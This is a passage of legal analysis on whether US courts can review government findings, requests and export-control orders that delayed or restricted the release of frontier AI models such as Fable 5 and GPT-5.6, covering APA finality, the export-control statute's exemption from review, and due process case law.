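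*Joshi* relied on a 2003 case that is closer to what reportedly happened to Anthropic in June. The Consumer Product Safety Commission told Reliable Automatic Sprinkler that it intended to make a preliminary finding that some of the company's sprinkler heads were hazardous, and asked the company to take corrective action voluntarily. The company could comply or risk having to defend itself at a hearing. The D.C. Circuit held that this was not final agency action because the Commission had not ordered the company to do anything. On that reasoning, Anthropic could not have used the APA to challenge the request to fix or withdraw Fable 5.

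All these findings were unreviewable because they lacked legal consequences. The letter in the D.C. Circuit's *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) was unreviewable because junior officials had written it. Soundboard technology lets call-centre workers play recorded clips instead of speaking. FTC staff wrote in 2009 that the robocall rules did not cover it, but in 2016 they changed their minds and gave the industry six months to comply. They stated firmly that soundboard calls would be lawful only if they met the rules, but stressed that these were staff views and did not bind the commissioners. Over a dissent, the D.C. Circuit held that the agency had not finished deciding. The association could have asked the commissioners for their own opinion but had not.

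The government could say the same of a report by CAISI's evaluators. The association also lost its free-speech argument because it made that argument only as part of its APA claim. A developer that thinks officials have violated the First Amendment should therefore bring a separate First Amendment claim.

### "Voluntary" measures that courts did review

Ginsburg's opinion in *Chamber of Commerce v. United States Department of Labor* (Ginsburg, 1999) is the best authority for a developer that says it had no real choice. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, planned to inspect about 12,500 relatively dangerous workplaces before the end of 1999. An employer could cut its chance of an inspection by 70 to 90% by joining a "cooperative" programme, which required more precautions than the law did. OSHA argued that joining was voluntary and that an employer that refused would face an inspection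 but no penalty.

The D.C. Circuit held that OSHA's programme was a rule and struck it down because OSHA had not asked for public comment first. Judge Douglas Ginsburg called the programme's voluntary form "but a veil for the threat it obscures". Inspections could last weeks, and OSHA did not deny that one could be as burdensome as a fine. OSHA had also left its inspectors no discretion, so an employer that stayed out knew it would be inspected. But the court was applying the workplace-safety statute and the APA's rule-making provisions, and did not analyse the two *Bennett* conditions. The decision is therefore stronger authority on what counts as a rule than on finality.

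The D.C. Circuit applied *Bennett* in *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000). States issue air-pollution permits under federal law, but the EPA can block them. In 1998 two senior EPA officials issued 19 pages of guidance on how closely states should make power stations and factories monitor their emissions. The guidance ended with a statement that its policies "do not represent final Agency action", as quoted by the law firm Honigman. The court dismissed this as boilerplate. It held that a document is binding in practice if the agency bases enforcement on it or leads companies or states to believe that permits will be invalid unless they follow it. The EPA had also admitted that its position on the disputed point was settled.

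In 2020 the same court reached the opposite result on another EPA guidance document about air permits, because the document left permitting authorities free to decide for themselves. The opinion called finality a "seemingly labyrinthine question" (D.C. Circuit, 2020).

An agency can also make a binding rule in a press release. For decades the EPA had accepted safety data from experiments in which companies gave pesticides to human volunteers. In December 2001 it announced that it "will not consider or rely on" such studies while it waited for advice from the National Academy of Sciences. In *CropLife America v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2003), the EPA told the D.C. Circuit that the announcement was a policy statement that courts could not review. The court had "little trouble" rejecting this argument, because the wording was unconditional and manufacturers could no longer use evidence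 that the agency had previously accepted. The EPA cited the sprinkler case, but the company in that case could still make its arguments at a hearing, while the pesticide makers would get no further chance.

The strongest precedent for challenging a factual finding is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016). Three companies wanted to mine peat on 530 acres in Minnesota. The Corps decided that the land contained "waters of the United States" because its wetlands affected a river about 120 miles away, so the companies would need a permit to put material into the wetlands. The Corps argued that its decision only described the land, and that the companies could mine anyway and defend themselves later, or apply for a permit and sue if they didn't get one.

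All eight justices ruled against the Corps. A finding that the land contained no federally regulated waters would have protected the companies from government enforcement for five years, so the opposite finding denied them a legal benefit. Mining without a permit risked heavy penalties, and the average applicant for this kind of permit spent 788 days and $271,596. The Court did not think a company should have to do either before suing. But the Corps also issued preliminary findings, which indicated only that regulated waters might be present and which the Court described as advisory. A CAISI report looks more like a preliminary finding.

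### The government's commitment to act

Most of these rulings depend on whether the government has committed itself to treating someone differently. OSHA had decided to inspect every employer that stayed out of its programme, and the EPA had decided to disregard a class of evidence. The publishers of the asbestos guide had made no decision about anyone's certificate. If customers or other officials remain free to ignore a finding, the harm comes from their choices, and courts won't review the finding. Courts may review it once an agency has decided how to use it.

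The principle does not fully explain why courts can review the FAA's findings on whether a proposed building near an airport would endanger aircraft. These findings are technically advisory, but *Joshi* accepts that courts can review them because bodies such as the Federal Communications Commission rely on them when deciding whether to permit a broadcasting tower. Yet the GSA had also relied on the EPA's smoking report. The difference seems to be that the FAA's findings are a regular part of another body's legal process, and the FAA makes them for that purpose. This is a difference of degree, and a developer could reasonably argue that CAISI's findings are becoming more like the FAA's.

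*Final Agency Action in the Administrative Procedure Act* (Hylas, 2017) criticises the second *Bennett* condition because it overlaps with the test for a legislative rule, meaning a rule that binds the public and normally requires notice and comment. A company that says an agency has disguised a binding rule as advice must therefore show that the advice is binding, and so nearly win its case, just to get into court. If it can't show this, it may have to wait until the agency enforces the policy against it, which may never happen to an AI developer that complies with every request.

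Judge Lin ruled that Hegseth's social media post about Anthropic was final agency action. The ruling fits well with *CropLife*, and together they suggest that a Cabinet secretary's firm instruction by telephone is not exempt from review just because he didn't write it down. But the ruling doesn't mean that advice counts as a command, and judges in Washington need not follow it.

### One finding in four situations

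Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased model with its safeguards off and finds that it can break into a well-defended company network. The developer thinks the result has little bearing on the product it plans to sell.

If CAISI sends the report only to the developer, a court will almost certainly refuse to review it. CAISI may have finished its testing, but the report doesn't change anyone's legal position, and the developer can still launch the next day. *Joshi* would probably be enough to end the case.

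The answer would be much the same if the NSA went further and classified the model as a "covered frontier model" under Executive Order 14409, because the order attaches no duty or legal protection to that label. This is so even though the classification looks more like the Army Corps' finding about the peat land, in that an official applies a threshold and reaches a formal conclusion. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes the order as part of a way of governing that relies on executive discretion and avoids rule-making and, where possible, the courts. The finality cases make that approach easier, since a classification with no legal effect is very hard to challenge. If Congress later required developers of covered models to wait 30 days, the NSA's classification would probably become reviewable under *Hawkes*.

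Suppose CAISI publishes the report and several large customers cancel their contracts. Review remains unlikely even though the loss is serious, because the asbestos and tobacco cases both treat lost business as the result of customers' choices. The best argument for review would be that CAISI had published something false or had set out to punish the developer. For example, its officials might have reported the result as a test of the product on sale, knowing they had switched the safeguards off. A judge might call that a sanction. Even then, the developer would have to deal with *Joshi*, which is more recent and treats damage to reputation as a practical consequence.

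In the third situation, ONCD and OSTP read the report and ask the developer to delay its launch. A challenge would probably fail, both because the offices may not be agencies and because, under the sprinkler case, a request for voluntary action is not final. In 1976, however, a California trial judge held that he could review a campaign by the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to make television networks clean up their early-evening programmes. In the asbestos case, the D.C. Circuit cited that decision as an example of deliberate regulation by informal means. But the 1976 decision carries little weight, because the Ninth Circuit had set the judgment aside in 1979.

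The developer would have a better chance if it could prove that the Commerce Department had adopted a policy of imposing export controls on anyone who launched without White House approval. Commerce is an agency, and the policy would resemble OSHA's plan to inspect everyone who refused to cooperate. The published facts about GPT-5.6 don't establish such a policy. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted the whole government to have approved the model, but nobody has shown that he had decided what would happen if it hadn't. The developer might also challenge the customer-by-customer clearance that Altman described, since the APA's definition of a licence includes an "approval" or other form of permission. The government would reply, as the White House did in July, that OpenAI never needed permission.

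The developer has its best chance in the fourth situation, where the GSA refuses to let federal agencies buy the model and gives CAISI's report as its reason. The developer can challenge the GSA's decision, which has direct legal effects, and attack the report as its basis. The government's lawyers accepted something like this in the tobacco case. They told the Fourth Circuit that a suit over the GSA's smoking ban might have been unobjectionable, but the companies had chosen to sue over the EPA's report instead.

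Whether the developer could also sue over CAISI's report would depend on how much discretion the GSA had. If officials merely found the report convincing, the tobacco case would block the claim. If a written policy required them to reject any model with an adverse CAISI finding, the finding would be much like the wildlife opinion in *Bennett*, and a court would probably review it. The government could avoid this by leaving officials some discretion in the policy, although a judge could look at whether they ever used it. *CropLife* allows a court to disregard a self-serving disclaimer if the record contradicts it.

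The APA is a poor way to challenge the power that the government used against Fable 5, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from review under the Act.

### What a judge would examine and could order

If the developer got past these obstacles, the judge would ask whether the agency had legal authority, followed the required procedure and acted reasonably. Reasonableness is judged under the "arbitrary and capricious" standard, which requires the agency to have considered the important evidence and explained how that evidence led to its decision. Judges look at the record the agency had at the time and ignore reasons that its lawyers think of later. Officials who acted on a telephone call could therefore have trouble defending their finding.

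A judge would leave it to the agency to decide whether the model was dangerous. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, which surely include the testing of AI models. The government would ask for still more deference on national security grounds. Executive Order 14409 contains no standard that a model must pass, so the government might also argue that the decision was "committed to agency discretion by law", which would exempt it from review under the APA.

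A judge can still notice gaps in the officials' reasoning without knowing much about AI. Officials would need to explain why testing a model without safeguards justified restricting a product that had them. If the developer had sent them evidence that weaker models could do the same things, like the evidence Anthropic later published about the Amazon jailbreak, they should have responded to it. They would also have to explain why they had not restricted comparable rivals. Much of the record might be classified. The judge could read it privately, but the developer might never see it.

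A procedural challenge might be stronger than a substantive one, because the judge would not have to second-guess the testers. If the finding or the policy built on it amounted to a legislative rule, the agency should normally have published a proposal and invited comments. Exceptions include military and foreign affairs functions and government contracts. The contracts exception would probably defeat this argument in the GSA example, but the GSA would still need good reasons.

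A court that rules against an agency usually sets the action aside and sends the matter back to the agency. In *CropLife* the court restored the EPA's earlier practice of considering each human study on its merits, until the agency made a proper rule. In the OSHA case the court left the agency free to adopt the same programme after taking comments. A developer that won might therefore face the same restriction again, once the agency had explained it better. It could not recover lost sales, because the APA does not allow money damages. It would also need a quick interim order, since the tobacco companies' case took more than nine years, while OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13 days.

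A court would achieve even less by setting aside a mere request. OpenAI was legally free to launch GPT-5.6 throughout June, so a judgment against the request would not have changed its legal position. It would have needed an order barring officials from punishing it for launching. Judge Alonso granted such an order in the Facebook case, but under the First Amendment.

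## Export-control orders and due process

If a developer refuses a request, officials can use whatever legal powers they have, and in June 2026 they used export control. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive goods, software or technology abroad, or sharing some of them with foreigners in the United States. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations.

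### "Is informed" letters

Most export-control rules are public and apply to everyone. BIS publishes a list of controlled items and another of foreign organisations that companies may not supply without a licence. But BIS can also send a private "is informed" letter telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, even if the item is not on a list, and competitors can keep selling similar products. BIS had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein notes, but the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

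BIS takes this power from paragraphs in several of its regulations, each tied to a particular danger. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) described paragraphs on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological uses. Its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) added military intelligence.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the June 12 letter, which threatened Anthropic with criminal and civil penalties if it gave foreign nationals access without a licence, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the licence requirement also covered transfers between and within foreign countries, and would last until BIS revised or withdrew it.

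Lutnick cited a statute and a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22. The regulation lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence if it sees "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" military-intelligence work for certain governments. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and also covers states such as Iran and North Korea. BIS presumes that it will refuse any licence application under this section.

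This is an odd basis for an order covering every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible. Commerce would probably rely on the word "diversion" to justify the order's breadth. Access sold to a customer in Oslo or Dubai could reach a Chinese spy agency through a reseller or a stolen account, so a ban limited to China would be easy to evade. That is a sensible reason for a wide order, but the regulation lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports", and Lutnick's order covered every possible export of the models.

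Under 50 U.S.C. 4817, which concerns emerging technologies, the president must set up a regular process in which several departments identify technologies that are "essential to the national security". Subsection (b)(1) requires Commerce to control them and allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required". Congress has therefore in effect approved "is informed" letters. However, the text reproduced by LegalFix limits this power to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and the identification process must include a period for public comment.

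No public record shows that anyone put Fable 5 through that process. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had completed it, in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). He could have cited BIS's 2018 request for comments on a long list of possible emerging technologies, which included artificial intelligence. But that request asked whether a whole field might contain something worth controlling and did not identify a particular kind of model. Commerce could also rely on its more general powers to restrict exports that threaten national security. If those powers were enough, the missing process might not matter.

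S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS doesn't need their agreement to send an "is informed" letter telling a company that it needs a licence.

Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it was "based on our evaluation of the risks". When the committee asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. S&P Global's account does not mention a specific CAISI finding about Fable 5, so the testimony only suggests that CAISI may have contributed to the decision.

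Kessler also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Executive Order 14409, which is supposed to be voluntary. The official who runs export controls had publicly attached a consequence to ignoring that path, which a coercion claim over GPT-5.6 lacked. His testimony, reported on July 17, came too late to show what OpenAI understood in June, but a developer facing a later request could cite it.

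### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Commerce's order was valid only if Anthropic was exporting something. When a customer abroad sends Fable 5 a request, Anthropic's servers run the model and return an answer over the internet, but the model itself stays on the servers. Rozenshtein considers whether the weights, the answers, or access to the running model might count as the export.

The weights are the easiest case, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. Sending them to a laboratory overseas would be an export in the ordinary sense. Giving them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco would probably be a "deemed export". Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has in law exported it to that person's home country. (The definition of a foreign person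 leaves out permanent residents.)

The order therefore had a fairly strong legal basis for foreign employees who handled the weights. But it may have been self-defeating, since Rozenshtein warned that it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Commerce restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees when it eased the order two weeks later, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

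The deemed-export rule is harder to apply to ordinary customers, because it requires a "release" and a customer who chats with Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code. *Harvard Law Review* relies on a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a person who sees an item briefly has not necessarily received a release of the technology in it. Theoretical access is not enough either, because it reveals nothing. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. If using a model is not a release, Commerce had no power under the deemed-export rule to restrict foreign users living in the United States.

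Users abroad raise a slightly different question, because sending an item out of the country is also an export. When a user in Paris gets an answer from a model, only the answer leaves the country. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The government could reply that legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that an agency already has.

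#### The government's arguments

Commerce has not published a full defence of its reading, but its lawyers would have several arguments. One is based on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have copied abilities from its models this way. If a rival can reproduce much of the technology by using a model enough, Commerce could argue that giving access to the model amounts to releasing the technology.

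*Harvard Law Review* responds by comparing chats to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chat should not count as a release just because it could be used for distillation. The comparison is good but imperfect, because distillation is a known commercial practice and BIS could reasonably decide that it deserves its own rule. Such a rule would be easier to defend if BIS had announced it before applying it to one company.

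A more promising argument, which Rozenshtein raises, is that the model's answers could be controlled exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer containing a working exploit might meet that definition, and it undoubtedly reaches the user. Commerce would then not need to show that the model itself had been transferred.

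But Lutnick's order named the models and did not identify any dangerous kind of output. Nearly all of Fable 5's output is unrelated to cyberattacks, so Commerce would have to defend a ban on all of it as a precaution. That defence depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards work, which was already in dispute. A licence requirement for exploit code would have matched the theory better, though Commerce might have doubted that Anthropic could enforce it.

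Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes a more practical case for the government. Export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and a model useful to both programmers and hackers is the sort of dual-use item they are meant to cover. If officials thought that a jailbreak was exposing dangerous abilities to foreigners, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. This argument explains why officials would want that power better than it shows that Congress granted it.

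Commerce might have done better to rely on a power that does not require an export. The 2018 Act lets it control some activities of Americans that support foreign weapons programmes or intelligence services, and Commerce used that power in the 2021 rule to cover military intelligence. Running a model for Russian military intelligence seems to count as support, wherever the weights are. But this power depends on what the customer does, so it could not justify denying access to every foreigner.

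Other legal options were no easier to use. The Biden administration had put model weights on the control list, but Trump's BIS rescinded that rule in May 2025. Treasury sanctions already restrict some cloud services to Russia, but they rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars the president from blocking "informational materials". Anthropic could argue that a model's answers fall into that category.

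Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 was exempt because the regulations do not cover software that its maker has published. *Harvard Law Review* calls this argument plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's better argument, that its customers never receive the model, because a company that says this will struggle to show that it has published the model.

On the text alone, Commerce has a good case about the weights but a poor one about foreigners chatting with Fable 5 inside the United States. Its case about users abroad is uncertain because it depends on how broadly a judge would interpret old terms when applying them to a new product. Commerce has not given up its reading. In his June 30 letter lifting the order, Lutnick told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence for exports of the models, "including deemed export", as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts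 Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### The exemption from the APA

A company that thinks an agency has misread a statute would normally sue under the APA, but Congress has barred such suits over export controls. Under 50 U.S.C. 4821, functions that officials exercise under the export-control law are exempt from most of the APA, including its sections on public notice and comment, formal hearings and judicial review. BIS therefore does not have to follow the APA's procedures before it sends an "is informed" letter, and a judge cannot use the APA to decide whether the letter was arbitrary.

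Congress had included a similar exemption in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which the National Academies described as the only major export-control statute to have one. When that law lapsed, presidents kept the regulations in force under emergency powers that had no such exemption. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit treated APA review as available, but the 2018 Act restored an exemption.

Civil penalties are an exception, because Commerce can impose them only after offering a formal hearing. But to get that hearing, Anthropic would have had to disobey the letter by continuing to serve foreign customers, and risk prosecution. In *Hawkes*, the peat-mining case, the Supreme Court thought it unfair to make a company take that sort of risk before it could see a judge, but that case was decided under the APA.

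FedEx's dispute with BIS shows how little recourse companies still have. In 2017, BIS accused FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and equipment to prohibited recipients in France and Pakistan. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle, then sued, arguing that BIS was punishing couriers for packages whose contents they did not know.

In *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce*, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the government's argument that section 4821 prevented the court from hearing FedEx's *ultra vires* claim, meaning its claim that BIS had exceeded its legal powers. He wrote that the section removes review under the APA but "says nothing about judicial review in general". Long before Congress passed the APA, courts could stop officials who had acted without legal authority, and they still can.

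FedEx lost anyway, and lost again on appeal. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, Millett (2022) wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the company had to show more than an ordinary legal mistake; officials must have "plainly and openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand". She repeated an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate last-minute throw in American football. The Supreme Court used the same phrase in a 2025 case about storing nuclear waste.

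The FedEx ruling also helps explain why Anthropic switched its models off for everyone. The court accepted that BIS can impose civil penalties on a company that did not know it was helping to break the rules, so Anthropic could not count on being excused if it served a foreigner by mistake. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

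#### A challenge to the June 12 letter

Anthropic did not sue over the letter, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion's most natural argument is that using Fable 5 is not an export, but this might well fail under the FedEx test. BIS explains the term "release" in its own regulations, and a judge could think the department had misread it and still not find the mistake blatant.

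The missing comment period may be the stronger point. Section 4817 requires an identification process with public comment, and the exemption from the APA does not excuse Commerce from a step the export statute itself requires. If officials relied on that section for a technology that had not been through that process, they arguably ignored a clear instruction from Congress. The government would answer that it could rely on other powers. It would also cite Judge Patricia Millett's view that courts owe the executive special deference on national security, which she called the "coup de grâce" for FedEx's case.

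A developer can't easily avoid that deference by citing *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. The Court based that decision on the APA's section on judicial review, which does not apply under section 4821. Donohue (2026) finds that the APA is playing a growing part in national security law as courts narrow its foreign-affairs exception, but that trend offers limited help here. Lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) said judges would decide how far that exception reaches. Judges have much less discretion with a statute that lists, section by section, which parts of the APA do not apply.

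Courts can also hear constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a dismissed CIA employee, the Supreme Court held that Congress must be very clear if it wants to keep such claims out of court. Section 4821 does not mention them, so a developer could still argue that Commerce violated the First Amendment or denied it fair procedure. Arguing simply that the order was unreasonable would fail. Bates rejected a claim of that kind from FedEx because export controls need only have some rational connection to national security.

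A developer that refuses an informal request risks an export order that it cannot challenge under the APA, because Congress exempted such orders from APA review. The request itself is not reviewable under the APA either, because it has no legal force. In most industries, an agency that moves from advice to a command can be sued, so it has a reason to be sure of its facts. An official who can threaten an export order has less to fear from the courts at either stage, and the developer knows this when it decides how to respond.

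Congress had reasons for this arrangement, since export decisions often depend on intelligence and a technology can't be recalled once it has reached a hostile government. Those reasons are stronger for shipments to particular countries than for an order that also removed a consumer product from the American market. Probably no one in Congress in 2018 had such an order in mind.

### What interest a delayed release affects

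A court will not consider how fairly officials behaved until the developer shows that they took some liberty or property from it.

Damage to a developer's reputation is not enough on its own to trigger due process protection. In 1972, police chiefs in the Louisville area sent about 800 shopkeepers a flyer with the names and photographs of "active shoplifters". It included Edward Davis, a newspaper photographer who had been arrested but not convicted. A judge dismissed the charge soon afterwards. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the flyer had not deprived Davis of liberty or property, however much it harmed his reputation.

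The Court distinguished *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), in which a police chief had put up notices in liquor shops naming a woman as an excessive drinker, and state law then made it illegal to sell her alcohol. She had lost a legal right as well as her good name. Lawyers call the requirement to show both losses "stigma plus".

A CAISI report that a model is dangerous is similar to the shoplifting flyer. Customers may leave, but the developer can still sell to anyone who wants the model. The due process analysis changes if another agency attaches a legal consequence to the report. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, which the Pentagon had put on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The label hurt Hesai's reputation and automatically made it ineligible for some government contracts, so the company was entitled to due process. A developer could make the same argument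 if a federal rule barred agencies from buying any model with an adverse CAISI finding.

#### Property and the wind farms in *Ralls*

If officials hold back a developer's model, the developer will more naturally claim a loss of property. The most useful precedent is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, in and around airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop work. President Obama then ordered the company to sell the projects.

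Ralls had met officials and answered their questions, but nobody had shown it the evidence or explained the concern. The D.C. Circuit held that before taking the company's property, the government had to tell it of the planned decision, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. Officials could keep the classified evidence secret.

Two other parts of the ruling would help an AI developer. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that this did not bar a claim about the procedure. Section 4821 is narrower than that bar, so it should not stop such a claim either. The court also rejected the government's argument that Ralls gave up its right to fair procedure by buying the projects without first seeking CFIUS approval, a step that was voluntary. By the same reasoning, a developer would not lose that right by launching a model without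 asking for a voluntary test.

But Ralls had to give up things it owned, whereas Anthropic kept its model and lost some of its market for 18 days. The government would cite *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea in which the Supreme Court said that no one has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. It would add that the order did not stop Anthropic from serving American customers and that Anthropic had chosen to cut them off.

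Anthropic could reply that courts treat contracts as property, that it had contracts with existing customers, and that cutting off everyone's access was the only way to obey the order. Anthropic seems to have the better argument, at least for contracts that the order directly forbade it to perform. OpenAI would have had more trouble making this argument, because GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale. In *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), the Supreme Court said that a business's assets are property but the activity of making a profit is not, so a court might see two weeks of lost sales as a lost opportunity rather than lost property.

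### Applying *Mathews v. Eldridge* to the June 12 letter

If the government has taken a protected interest, courts decide how much process it owed by using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his medical file, and he wanted a hearing before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court told judges to weigh:

- how much the person stands to lose
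- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far more procedure would help
- what the government needs, including the cost and delay of extra steps

Eldridge lost. The Court thought written medical evidence was reliable enough, since he could see the reasons, answer in writing and have a full hearing later.

Anthropic had a great deal to lose, because the order took its best product off the market and the company had no practical way to recover the lost revenue. But the loss was temporary, and its older models stayed on sale.

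The existing procedure did little to prevent mistakes. Anthropic reportedly had about 90 minutes' notice, although in its own statement that evening it mentioned only when the letter arrived. Even if it had 90 minutes, it could do little with them because the letter did not describe the security concern. Anthropic had to work from a report it believed was the basis for the order. It was in much the same position as Ralls, which had to guess what to rebut.

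More procedure would probably have helped. Anthropic mainly argued that rival models could find the same flaws, which officials could have checked within days by running the tests themselves. The evidence was a technical report and some software, which people can dispute in writing as easily as a medical file. Judge Lin made a similar point about the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. The argument is a little weaker for Fable 5, because the jailbreak was real and the disagreement was about how much it mattered.

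The government's best argument is that it had to act quickly. If officials believed hackers might copy the jailbreak over the weekend, they could not wait for an exchange of letters. Courts have long accepted this kind of argument. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry they thought had gone bad, and the Supreme Court held that they could destroy such food without a prior hearing. The owner could sue afterwards, and the inspectors would then have to prove that the poultry was rotten.

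Commerce may also have given Anthropic some warning. If David Sacks is right that officials first asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, it knew roughly what worried them and had a chance to reply. More than two weeks of talks followed. When Lutnick partly lifted the order on June 26, he wrote that Anthropic had addressed the risks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government could argue that this process amounted to a prompt hearing.

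These arguments could excuse the lack of a hearing on the Friday afternoon, but they don't explain why the letter contained no reasons. Officials could have attached a one-page unclassified summary without losing any time, particularly as Anthropic already seemed to have the report. In the talks, Commerce had not promised an answer by any date or said what would satisfy it, and the formal alternative was to apply for a licence that BIS presumed it would refuse. The owner of the poultry could also make the inspectors prove their case in an ordinary lawsuit. Section 4821 makes that very hard for an exporter, so fair procedure inside the department matters more.

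A fair application of *Mathews* would probably let Commerce suspend access at once but require it to give unclassified reasons with the letter or very soon after, and to consider a written reply within days. On the public facts, the June 12 letter did not meet these requirements. It is less certain that judges in Washington would agree. In the Hesai case, the D.C. Circuit rejected a general appeal to national security as a reason for skipping notice. A month later, however, a panel of the same court upheld the second supply-chain designation, although Anthropic had also raised due process in that case, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse notes.

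### What the government would owe for a finding, a request and an order

The Constitution requires no process for a finding alone. CAISI can send a developer a damaging report without hearing its side, and under *Paul v. Davis* it can probably publish the report too. Letting the developer check the facts first would still be good practice.

The classified threshold in Executive Order 14409 does not change this for now. The NSA can tell a developer that its model is a "covered frontier model" without explaining the test, because the label has no legal consequences. If Congress required developers of covered models to wait before launching, the secrecy would become a problem, because a company can't design a model to stay below a threshold it isn't allowed to see, or show that officials measured the model wrongly.

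*Ralls* would let the government keep the threshold secret, but officials might have to limit the effect of that secrecy on the developer. In a 2012 case about a charity accused of supporting terrorism, the Ninth Circuit faulted the Treasury for not offering an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence. Both would be practical for a frontier developer, which probably has cleared staff already. The order's provision for asking early whether a model is covered would also help if the answer included reasons. If the dispute reached court, the government could show classified evidence to the judge alone, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Judicial review of agency action* provides for export cases.

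A request normally requires no process either, because the government has not taken a launch date that the developer agreed to give up. The question is harder when the developer agrees under pressure. Courts have faced a similar problem with public employees who resign and later say they had no choice. Courts presume that a resignation is voluntary, but treat it as a dismissal if the employer obtained it by coercion or deceit. The standard is demanding. In *Hargray v. City of Hallandale* (1995), the Eleventh Circuit found that a city worker had resigned voluntarily even though his alternative was to face possible criminal charges.

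OpenAI would have trouble meeting that standard over GPT-5.6, because nobody is known to have threatened it and it had lawyers and time to think. A developer whom an official had explicitly threatened with an export order would have a stronger case. If that developer succeeded, the government could hardly defend its procedure, because there would be no written reasons, no evidence to inspect and perhaps no official who admitted to having made a decision.

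An order requires the most process. The developer should get notice, the unclassified reasons and a real chance to answer them, before the order if there is time and promptly afterwards if there isn't. But a victory on these grounds would be limited. In Ralls, the D.C. Circuit ordered the government to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court did not return the company's wind farms, and it left the president free to reach the same decision again.

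## Lawsuits, records requests and Congress: who can hold officials to account

To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which means showing an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. A developer under an export order has standing because the order stops it from selling. A developer that has agreed to a request has a weaker case for standing. The government would argue that OpenAI chose to stagger GPT-5.6 and so caused its own loss. It could cite *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), in which the Supreme Court held that people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a harm they merely fear. OpenAI could reply that officials had asked for the delay that cost it sales.

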